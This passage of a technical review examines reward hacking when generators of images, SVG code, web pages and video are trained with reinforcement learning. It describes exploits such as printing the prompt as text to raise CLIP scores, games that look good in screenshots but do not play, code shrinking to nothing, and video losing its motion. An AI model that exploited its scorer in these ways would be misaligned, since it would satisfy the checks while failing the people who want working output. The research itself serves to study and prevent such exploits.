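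Black and colleagues had no fix for this, so they checked the saved versions of each model by hand and kept the last one from before the model began to deteriorate.

It is tempting to blame the wording, since "what is happening in this image?" is a vague question. Asking how many turtles there are would have made the criterion explicit, and it might have helped. But a judge that takes lettering as evidence about the scene can do so whichever question it gets, and Black and colleagues did not test a narrower one. (Text also turned up in vector graphics trained under a stricter rubric, as a later section describes.)

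Putting text in an image is much easier in SVG, which has a built-in text element. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained a policy to draw from written descriptions, it learned to print the prompt on the picture word for word. This raised the CLIP score, because CLIP places an image of a sentence close to the sentence itself. They then deleted text elements before rendering and added a larger vision-language judge to the reward.

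*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in CLIP rewards but uses a harsher fix. Any output that contains a text element gets a format score of zero, which cancels the rest of its reward. Deleting the text only makes it useless to the policy, while a zero score trains the policy to avoid it. Both fixes are a problem for a user who asks for a shop sign and may well want words on it. Neither removes the scorer's weakness, so a policy can still build letters out of lines and curves, much as Black's diffusion model painted them in pixels.

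Programmatic checks can also misjudge outputs. The rules in *CogEvol* checked the geometry of elements declared as charts, and the policy began to fake charts out of styled text, which escaped those checks, so the explicit criterion helped to cause the problem. The developers added a penalty for pseudo-charts. The rule engine went through five versions, each of which fixed something the policy had just learned to exploit.

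### Qualities nobody scored

Black and colleagues also trained a policy to produce images that compress badly, rewarding large JPEG file sizes at a fixed resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. The policy first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG encodes inefficiently. Later the animals named in the prompts disappeared, leaving only noise. File size was a clear criterion and was measured exactly, but the reward also needed a second criterion, such as a check that the animal was still recognisable.

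The length reward of Rodriguez and colleagues was missing a lower limit. Supervised training had left their models writing far too much code, in one case about 2,500 tokens more than the reference drawings on average. They therefore added a reward for compactness, in which $L$ is the length of the policy's code and $G$ is the length of the reference:

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ L - G/2)}{G}\right)^2,$$

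clipped to the range from −1 to 1. For a reference of 1,000 tokens it gives these values:

| Length of the policy's code | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1 (clipped from −1.25) |
| 1,500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 |

A drawing's code earns a reward of only 0.75 when it is as long as the reference, so the policy can raise its reward by cutting the code in half. Below 500 tokens the reward stays at 1, so the formula doesn't penalize further shortening. In some runs, the code kept getting shorter until the output became unusable.

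The paper's description of the reward doesn't match its printed formula. According to the description, lengths below half the reference "still receive increasingly higher rewards", with a peak of 1 at exactly half, but the formula gives every length below half the same reward. Either the training software differed from the formula or the description is imprecise.

The printed formula could probably cause a collapse on its own. As long as some rollouts in a group are longer than half the reference, the shorter ones get a higher length reward, so training favours short code in general. Once the code has become too short, the length term doesn't push it back up. Rodriguez and colleagues had also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, which removed the pull towards the base model. Only the image terms were left to prevent the collapse, and they evidently weren't strong enough.

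The researchers tried a lower limit, an easy criterion to write, by giving a fixed reward of −1 to any code shorter than half the reference. Training was more stable when they instead kept the formula, cut its weight to 0.1 at first and raised it gradually. They don't explain why the limit worked less well. One likely reason is that it puts the length with the highest reward right next to a two-point drop, so a small random change in length can sharply reduce the reward. With the final recipe, the code's average length was within about 250 tokens of the reference average.

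Other SVG policies have had the opposite problem of writing code that is too long. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that the policy tends to stack redundant elements, which lengthen the code without improving the picture. In *RULER* (2026), icons grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300 as the policy added overlapping strokes that raised an aesthetic score. The efficiency reward in *RefineSVG* stays at its maximum until the code exceeds a set length, then falls smoothly to zero. This formula also sets no minimum length, but it stops rewarding shorter code below a threshold that the designers can set well above half the reference length.

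Sameness across pictures is harder to fix with a criterion. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models that several methods had trained on the LAION aesthetic score. At equal scores of about 7, the pictures from two earlier methods, including Black's, had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. Each picture may be attractive by itself, and the scorer rates one picture at a time, so it cannot penalize them for looking alike. Neither can a rubric that a judge applies to each picture separately. Catching this would take a score for the whole set.

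The choice of scorer can also determine qualities that nobody specified. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* compares policies trained with CLIP as the scorer against policies trained with SigLIP, a related network that also matches images with text. The CLIP policies used plain colour names such as "red" and "blue", while the SigLIP policies tended to use muted shades. This isn't reward hacking, since neither palette is clearly wrong. Policies in the same project also started adding details that the prompts had not mentioned, such as sprinkles on a cake, which made the scenes more complete even though completeness wasn't scored.

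In video, reward training often puts motion at risk. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen preference model that scores videos in the generator's compressed internal representation. Without a second training objective to anchor the generator, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. With the anchor, training looked much healthier if judged only by the reward, which rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps. Over the same period, however, a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and a measure of image quality from 67.91 to 64.23.

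A separate criterion for motion would probably have helped here. But at step 500 the preference model gave generated videos an average score of 0.753 and real videos 0.554, so its scores were also wrong for the qualities it did measure.

### Games that looked good and did not play

The most thoroughly investigated case also comes from *CogEvol*. The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write interactive pages, including educational games. The reward combined visual quality, content and appearance at different screen sizes, all judged from still images. In one run, games made up a third of the training data, more than any other type of page. Their score fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, while the other types the developers had emphasised improved. The games opened with an attractive first screen but then didn't work.

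The developers added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates the controls, and a rule that gives a page zero if it fails outright, however good it looks. They then retrained from the same starting point, with the same data and schedule. This time the score on games rose by 5.8 points. At 27 billion parameters, the model trained on the new reward scored 57.6 on games, compared with 18.8 for the one trained on the old reward.

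These scores need some care, because a model trained on the new reward should do well on a test that uses the same scorer. Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. When people tried complete courses, 6 of 24 pages from an earlier build were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the new model, and all eight games in the second round were playable. This was not a controlled comparison, because the prompts differed between rounds. On an outside benchmark of 127 computer-science topics, the new reward raised the number of pages without browser errors from 116 to 123. The benchmark's main score, which compares each page's interactive structure with an ideal one, fell slightly, from 57.96 to 57.50.

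The old reward lacked an explicit criterion that the game must respond to input. Adding this criterion to a rubric would not have been enough without a way to measure it, because a judge cannot tell from a screenshot whether a game responds.

The report's conclusion that "what the reward cannot measure, RL will quietly destroy" is too strong as a general rule. The new reward does not score mixed languages on a page either, but that defect did not get worse. It appeared on 6 of 24 pages before the change and 4 of 30 after it.

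### Frequency and cause

None of these reports gives the frequency of reward hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues mention "several instances" and describe the notable ones, but don't report how many runs had no such problem. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds blank images, blurry video frames and gigantic text overlays to the list of known exploits, also without a frequency. Over-optimisation can vary by prompt even within one run. Black and colleagues trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward, checked it with the aesthetic predictor, and found significant over-optimisation on one prompt, "four wolves in the park", within 25,000 reward queries.

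Developers also have to notice an exploit before they can report it. Misspelled turtles are easy to notice. The 27-billion-parameter model with the broken games looked only mediocre under the old judge, which measured a drop of 9.7 points on games, whereas the new scorer measured a drop of about 36. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent exploits that look strange, compared with those whose output looks plausible.

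The causes of these exploits are just as uncertain. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artwork. They suggest that the pretraining data may contain more cartoons than photographs of such scenes, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. They tested neither explanation, and only the second involves the reward. Rodriguez and colleagues both deleted text elements and added a new judge, so we can't tell from their report what effect each repair had. The retraining in *CogEvol* isolates the effect of the reward much better, but it changed two parts of the reward at once and covered only one family of models. To find causes that hold beyond one run, researchers have to vary the reward systematically and look for the same faults each time, as Hong and colleagues did with several types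 of reward for text-to-image models.

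## Tracking studies: what gets worse while the reward rises

In a tracking study, researchers train a generator on one reward and regularly score its pictures with measures not used in training. If the reward rises while the other scores fall, the generator may be improving its reward at the expense of something people care about. Researchers can then repeat the run with a different reward to separate the losses caused by one reward from those that appear every time.

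The held-out measures are also proxies and are easy to misread. An aesthetic score may fall because garish colours have returned to normal, which most people would call an improvement. A video that stops moving scores higher on consistency between frames. Because HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetics predictor all build on CLIP, a fall in all three is weaker evidence than a fall in three unrelated measures. A tracking study can show that two measures have diverged and when, but researchers need human ratings or a test with a known answer to find out which one is right.

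### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The first was HPS, and the second was Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in a text. The third was an alignment judge, a vision-language model fine-tuned to assess whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. They evaluated each run on the rewards it did not use and on five other held-out scores, including the image-quality network DeQA.

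| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Detector, alignment judge | Vivid, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes built around the named objects |
| Alignment judge | Alignment judge | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes built around the named objects |

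The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes) did not rise consistently under any reward. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Training on HPS made the objects less accurate. The detector has a much more explicit criterion, but training on it still made the pictures plainer. This fits the omission argument that whatever the reward leaves out is at risk. The curves don't show how serious these declines were, though. HPS gives high scores to vivid colours, so a lower HPS score may simply mean that a picture is less vivid.

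Detector training again raised the detector and alignment judge scores with the larger Janus-Pro-7B, but the HPS, aesthetic predictor and DeQA scores did not improve.

### Flaws that the rewards missed

Some faults appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues found misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They called these structural artifacts and suspected that the rewards could not detect them.

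To test this, they collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people judged one to be clean and the other visibly flawed. A scorer earned 1 for scoring the clean image higher and 0.5 for a tie. The last column of the table leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining pairs that the scorer ranked correctly.

| Scorer | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy | Correct when not tied |
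|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 39.6% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 41.6% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51.5% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53.5% |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 73.6% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78.2% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68.2% |
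| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 80.5% |

The low accuracies have different causes. The detector and the alignment judge gave most pairs identical scores, but when the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. GRPO makes no update from a group of rollouts with tied rewards, so these rewards mostly have no effect on artifacts. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor were less accurate than random guessing, and chance does not easily explain the gap over 202 pairs. If they also score flawed images higher during training, they would encourage artifacts.

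It is less clear that training made artifacts more common. Hong and colleagues also used EvalAlign, a benchmark whose faithfulness score covers how well a picture agrees with reality. The untrained 1B model scored 0.764, and the models trained on the four rewards scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The untrained 7B model scored 0.869, and the trained ones scored between 0.854 and 0.896. The rewards failed to remove an existing fault, which is misspecification but not reward hacking.

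### Rewriting the judge's question

ArtifactReward, the scorer in the last row of the table, is the general-purpose judge Qwen2.5-VL-7B with unchanged weights and a better-worded question. Hong and colleagues started with a short question and about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure asked the judge the question about the images, analysed a sample of its mistakes and proposed new wordings. It kept the wordings that made the correct answers most probable, then repeated the process.

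The first question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The optimised version is longer and differs in three ways.

| | First question | Optimised question |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flaw | Anything that looks unrealistic | Irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors or other anomalies that harm realism |
| What to ignore | Not stated | Deliberate artistic styles and intended surreal elements |
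| How to answer | Not stated | YES or NO |

The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Hong and colleagues don't report how the first question did on the 202 pairs, so the result doesn't show how much the more explicit criteria helped. Some of the gain over HPS may come simply from asking a capable judge about artifacts at all. Hong and colleagues also don't say the pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat inflated. The optimised question is only partly explicit. It doesn't mention extra limbs or bent rackets, and "anomalies that could affect realism" is nearly as vague as the original wording.

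Its effect in training is easier to judge, because Hong and colleagues ran each reward with and without it. They tested the models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require background knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the pictures. The overall score gives consistency with the prompt a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetics 0.1. These are the results for the 1B model:

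| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.382 |
| Alignment judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| Alignment judge + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 |
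| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all four runs, by 0.085 to 0.145, and consistency rose slightly too. The aesthetic grade fell in the two runs that included HPS and rose in the other two. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour, and the pattern supports this explanation, since only HPS had exaggerated the colours. So adding this criterion did not simply move the damage to another measured property, as a strong version of the omission argument implies it would. However, the benchmark doesn't measure everything that could have suffered, such as variety across pictures.

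The table also shows that held-out measures can move in opposite directions. When Hong and colleagues trained the 1B model on the detector, the aesthetic predictor's score fell, but GPT-4o's aesthetic grade rose from 0.379 to 0.440. The two measures used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Every reward, even HPS, raised all three of GPT-4o's grades for the 1B model.

The 7B model gives a clearer case of reward hacking. Hong and colleagues report that HPS training raised its aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. The HPS-trained model also scored below the base model on a second benchmark, which used two different judges, in both picture quality and agreement with the prompt. The results may differ from the 1B model's because the stronger model had less room for easy improvement, like the toy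 model after its spare capacity runs out. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661, but consistency, at 0.426, remained below the base model's. The study did not have people rate the trained models' pictures.

### When more detail lowers the score

A scorer can also penalise a picture for being too rich. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, trace this to the way CLIP compares a picture with a text. They approximate the score in terms of information:

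$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}.$$

Here $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ is what the picture and prompt share, and $I(v\mid t)$ is everything else in the picture, such as texture and atmosphere. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture that captures 3 of them and adds 5 of its own scores $3/\sqrt{4 \times 8} \approx 0.53$. A richer picture that captures 3.2 and adds 12.8 matches the prompt better but scores only $3.2/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.40$. The formula is a rough model of CLIP, which computes its score differently.

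Two tests checked the effect. In the first, a language model rewrote short prompts into more detailed ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo made pictures from both versions. In the second, each scorer compared a picture made from a detailed prompt with the picture users had preferred in the Pick-a-Pic data.

| Scorer | Mean score, short prompts | Mean score, detailed prompts | Richer picture scored higher than users' choice |
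|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | 52.8% |
| BLIP image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 | 77.8% |

The effect is clear for CLIP and BLIP but tiny for HPSv2 and PickScore, which usually gave the richer picture the higher score in the second test. Ba and colleagues also assume that the richer picture is better, since they labelled it the best of each set because of how they made it, without asking people to compare the pictures. A detailed prompt can add things the user never wanted, in which case a lower CLIP score may be fair.

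They also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by passing gradients from the scorer straight into the generator, without reinforcement learning. Training on CLIP made the model collapse, and its GenEval score dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on PickScore raised the aesthetic score from 6.555 to 6.924, the highest of any reward they tried, so someone tracking only that score would have picked this model as the best. But its GenEval colour score fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and sample pictures had distorted styles and colours.

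They trained two scorers to replace these rewards. One measures whether the picture contains what the prompt asks for, without treating additional content as a mismatch. For the ordinary pictures in its training data, the target is based on

$$\min\big(\text{CLIP}/\theta,\ 1\big),$$

so once the match reaches the threshold $\theta$, a higher CLIP score brings no further gain. The richest pictures simply get a target of 1. The other scorer looks at the picture alone and learned to rank the richer pictures first.

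Ten annotators compared the resulting models with the original on 300 prompts. The model trained on the first scorer won 56.2 percent of comparisons, and the one trained on the picture-only scorer won 70.9 percent. The picture-only scorer is about as vague as a reward can be, since it is given neither the prompt nor a named property to score. Even so, a vague reward can work well over a limited amount of training if its examples steer the model toward pictures that people like.

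### Video rewards that stop the motion

Motion is the property most often lost in video. In the *CoRe* run described among the case reports, dynamic degree, the share of test clips with noticeable movement, fell from 68 to 28 percent (from 49 to 20 of 72 clips) while the frozen reward rose. A measure of how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame rose from 96.35 to 97.59, so someone checking only that measure would have thought training was successful.

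In another run against a fixed reward, the videos kept almost all their motion after 500 steps, but imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 60.01. So knowing what a reward omits is not enough to predict which omitted property will get worse. The paper's explanation is that the generator moves into regions where the reward model has no training examples. By the end of the first run, the generated clips had also become more alike in the features the reward model uses.

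The remedy in *CoRe* is to retrain the reward along with the generator. For each generator update, the reward model takes ten steps on the generator's latest videos. It learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, such as static clips. The poor real videos matter because a model that only separated real from generated might reward any video that looks real, however dull. (This resembles the adversarial rewards for still images that a later section covers.)

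Updating the reward was not enough by itself. In two runs that did this, motion rose above 83 percent and then collapsed to between 16 and 20 percent. The reward model barely distinguished real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55, but the generator's target was fixed at 0.9, so training kept pushing it towards a score it could never reach. The final method instead sets the target to the score of a real video for the same prompt, and stops pushing once the generated video matches it. It also pulls the generator's internal features towards those of the real video.

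In the main results, this method had a dynamic degree of 86.72 after 600 steps. Its imaging quality was 64.40, still below the untrained model's 67.91, and its subject consistency fell to 92.89. The appendix lists somewhat lower values for its two runs of the method, with dynamic degree at 81.9 and 84.7 and imaging quality at 61.2 and 61.5. So the method seems to preserve motion but lose some image quality.

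In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mind missing motion, which these runs don't measure. They took edited videos and made worse copies by holding every second or every fourth frame, or by freezing the first frame for the whole clip. The 25 raters preferred the original to the every-second-frame version in 96 percent of votes and to the every-fourth-frame version in 98 percent.

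Automatic scores often ranked a worse copy first. A composite of instruction-following, similarity to the source video and temporal consistency did so in 97 percent of cases, which dropped to 62 percent without the temporal-consistency term. Choosing at random would do so 75 percent of the time, because three of the four versions are worse copies. The overall scores of two learned video rewards were close to random, at 76 and 80 percent.

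VideoReward, one of those learned rewards, has a separate score for motion quality. This score rated a worse copy above the original in 98 percent of cases, and on average it rated fully frozen clips above the originals. The reward scores the right property separately but measures it badly, a weakness that neither the compression argument nor the omission argument covers and that a longer list of criteria would not fix.

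Li and colleagues then trained two video generators on different rewards, again by passing gradients directly, and measured the change in motion.

| Training reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

Although optical flow estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames, the reward that used it caused the largest loss of motion in CogVideoX-2b. The composite reward sharply reduced motion in one generator and increased it in the other, so the same flaw in a reward can affect models differently. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss; the damage occurred when optimisation could push the generator beyond its usual outputs.

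Their motion-aware reward receives the differences between frames as an extra input. Its bad training examples are clips with suppressed motion and clips with added random jitter. The jittery clips keep it from just rewarding more movement. On the test with held and frozen frames, it ranked the original first in every case.

Rewards for single frames cause a related problem, a loss of motion. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) compares applying ImageReward to a video's last frame with applying it to randomly chosen frames. Using random frames lowered the measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. The suggested reason is that ImageReward scores each frame separately, without information about movement.

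### Sums that trade one criterion for another

When a reward adds up separate scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, one score can fall while the total rises. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B with the existing DanceGRPO scheme and all three scores in the reward. Motion rose from 0.291 to 0.302 and agreement with the prompt from −1.914 to −1.172, but visual quality fell from 3.448 to 3.412. The fall is small, but it happened even though visual quality was part of the reward. With fixed weights, a loss in visual quality can be outweighed by gains in the other two scores. Flicker or camera shake can also raise a motion score.

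The paper describes a second problem, saturation. As training proceeds, one of the scores may become nearly the same for all rollouts in a group. It then tells GRPO little about which rollout is best, and what remains is mostly noise. The proposed method, TaRoS, changes the weights for each group of rollouts:

$$w_j \propto \exp\Big(h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S_j - S_{j+1}\big]\Big).$$

Here $\bar r_j$ is the group's average on criterion $j$, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, and $h$ is a smooth function that rises with the average. The spread index $S_j$ is 0 when all rollouts score the same and 1 when only one scores above zero. The formula favours criteria whose average has passed the threshold but on which the rollouts' scores still differ.

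With the same three criteria, TaRoS raised visual quality to 3.501, motion to 0.309 and agreement with the prompt to −0.711. Scores from an aesthetic predictor outside the reward were nearly the same for both methods, at 5.246 for the fixed weights and 5.252 for TaRoS. Most of the benefit may come from the thresholds rather than the spread term. Four rollouts scoring 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a spread index of only about 0.02, so the term would hardly affect the weights at the tested values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 0.5.

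In a study with 65 raters, 51.8 percent of responses favoured TaRoS on visual quality and 16.9 percent favoured the untrained generator. Because the comparison was with an untrained generator, the votes don't show that changing the weights works better than keeping them fixed. Li, Liang and colleagues say the method reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

They also compared two judges on 2,000 real videos grouped by subject. VideoAlign's scores varied far more between subjects (coefficient of variation 55.84) than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's (3.4). They conclude that VideoAlign is biased towards certain content, which a policy could exploit by drifting towards those subjects. That is plausible, but a judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also have low variation, so this test alone can't show that Qwen2.5-VL-72B is the better judge.

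### Testing a shortcut directly

Designers can also build a suspected exploit by hand and see how their reward scores it. In *EgoForge*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that generates first-person videos of tasks such as pouring coffee. Their reward combines four groups of criteria: whether the video reaches the goal, the surroundings stay the same, the events are physically and causally plausible, and the picture is clear. GPT-5.5 judges the first three using a written scale for each item, and fixed formulas compute the last.

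Part of the goal score compares the end of the video with a picture of the finished task. An obvious way to exploit this is to show that picture for the whole clip. Shen and colleagues made such a clip, and it scored 0.82 on visual alignment but only 0.21 on temporal causality and 0.30 on keeping the surroundings the same. These low scores outweighed the high one, leaving the clip with a total of 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos.

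However, a completely still clip is easy for a judge to penalize. Li, Gao and colleagues found that a vision-language judge marked down frozen clips but gave clips with mildly reduced motion about the same scores as the originals. A policy could therefore score better with a clip that moves just enough to avoid the penalty, and Shen and colleagues did not report a test with such clips.

Shen and colleagues did test whether each of the four groups of criteria mattered by leaving out one at a time. Leaving out any group worsened all seven evaluation measures. Motion error rose most when temporal causality was left out, from 2.83 to 3.70. Three of the seven measures were part of the reward, and Shen and colleagues exclude them when they argue that the model was not hacking its reward. The other four also improved with training. Ratings from 20 human annotators improved too. On a five-point scale,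 agreement with the instruction rose from 3.94 to 4.75 and smoothness of motion from 4.02 to 4.25.

This is stronger evidence than automatic measures alone, but the training was a weak test of the reward. According to the implementation details, all 12,000 scored videos came from the model before this stage of training. The policy could learn which of its existing behaviors scored well, but the judge never scored any behavior that emerged during training. In the *CoRe* runs, where the reward scored new videos from the generator throughout training, motion sometimes improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

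## Rewards a program can check: object counts, rendered text, mazes

Many of the failures described so far came from a judge or preference model that scored the right property badly. Checkable rewards don't depend on an overall judgment, and they use the most explicit criteria, such as four giraffes, the word OPEN, or the shortest route through a maze. The JPEG and viewBox exploits showed that an exact measurement can also go wrong, but people do ask for four giraffes, while nobody wants a large JPEG for its own sake. If explicit criteria were enough to prevent reward hacking, training on these rewards should be safe.

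### How a program scores a picture

*GenEval* builds its 553 prompts from templates. Each prompt names one or two of 80 everyday objects, and some add a number from two to four, one of 11 colours, or a position such as "to the left of". For "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign", the scoring program works as follows:

1. An object detector outlines every object it recognises and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The program keeps those above 0.3.
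2. The program checks that the list contains a giraffe and a stop sign.
3. It crops the picture to each object and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the best match from captions such as "a photo of a brown giraffe", one for each colour.
4. If the prompt specifies a position, the program compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.

A picture passes the benchmark only if everything is right, but Liu and colleagues gave partial credit during training. For example, a picture of a brown giraffe beside a brown stop sign earns the part of the reward for correct objects but not the part for colour.

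Counting prompts use a stricter confidence threshold of 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra objects when a picture contains several of one kind. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds five, with confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.71. The program drops the last one, counts four and gives the full reward of 1, even if a viewer can see five. If the prompt asked for two giraffes and the detector found five above the threshold, the reward would be $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$, because the printed formula has no lower limit.

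The text reward uses prompts of the form "A sign that says…", followed by the exact words. A text reader transcribes the picture, and the formula given earlier scores the transcript by its edit distance from those words. If the prompt asks for FRESH BREAD (11 characters with the space) and the sign reads FRESH BRAED, two letters need replacing, so the reward is $1 - 2/11 \approx 0.82$. A sign that reads FRESH BREAD OPEN DAILY earns 0 because it has 11 extra characters. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) uses a version that adds a completeness score to a similarity score, then subtracts a penalty.

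### The cost of leaving out the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, rendered text and PickScore, with and without the KL penalty. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA measures distortion and damaged texture, and the other scores are the learned measures described earlier.

| Training | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic predictor | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
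|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
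| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, both checkable rewards lowered all five quality scores, and GenEval training lowered them the most. The omission argument predicts this, because the GenEval reward is the same for a crisp giraffe and a smeared one as long as the detector recognises both.

The gains on the tasks themselves seem real. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on positions and from 0.50 to 0.95 on counting. In a separate test, a policy trained on 60 kinds of object scored 0.90 on 20 kinds it had not trained on, compared with 0.64 for the base model. A policy that had only learned the detector's quirks for particular objects would probably not have improved this much on new ones. Training another policy on counts of two to four raised its accuracy at drawing five or six objects from 0.13 to 0.48. On a different benchmark,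 T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though the texture score fell slightly.

Training on PickScore without the penalty caused a different problem. The five quality scores rose, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues base this on sample pictures and report no measure of diversity. The five scores rate pictures one at a time, so they could not have shown the loss of variety. Liu and colleagues also point out that these scores overlap with PickScore, which may explain why they rose.

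Here the KL penalty did more than the early stopping that Gao and colleagues had found in language models. In the GenEval runs, the policies with and without it reached the same 0.95, with DeQA scores of 4.01 and 2.77. The penalised run took longer to get there. A likely reason is that countless pictures satisfy a prompt for four giraffes, and the penalty favours those closest to what the base model would have drawn. The base model then supplies the sharpness and texture that the reward leaves out. This works only for qualities the base model already has, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. (A later section covers other remedies that keep the same criterion, such as GRPO-Guard and an adversarial reward for images.)

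Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found that the KL penalty can improve the GenEval score itself. They observed that Flow-GRPO adds too much noise while sampling, so the scorer receives visibly noisy pictures. Their method, Flow-CPS, keeps the noise at the level the model expects. They left out the KL penalty in most experiments because it slows training, but on GenEval this led to "significant performance degradation or model collapse" with both samplers. Their results table shows a much smaller drop, from 0.97 for both samplers with the penalty to 0.95 and 0.94 without it. Both accounts can be true if the table gives the best score before each run declined. Wang and Yu report no separate measure of image quality for these runs.

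Cleaner pictures raised the final scores for PickScore and HPSv2 but not for GenEval. Wang and Yu attribute the GenEval result to scores being close to their maximum. Alternatively, the detector may recognise objects well enough through the noise that noise barely lowers the reward.

### When the checker is wrong

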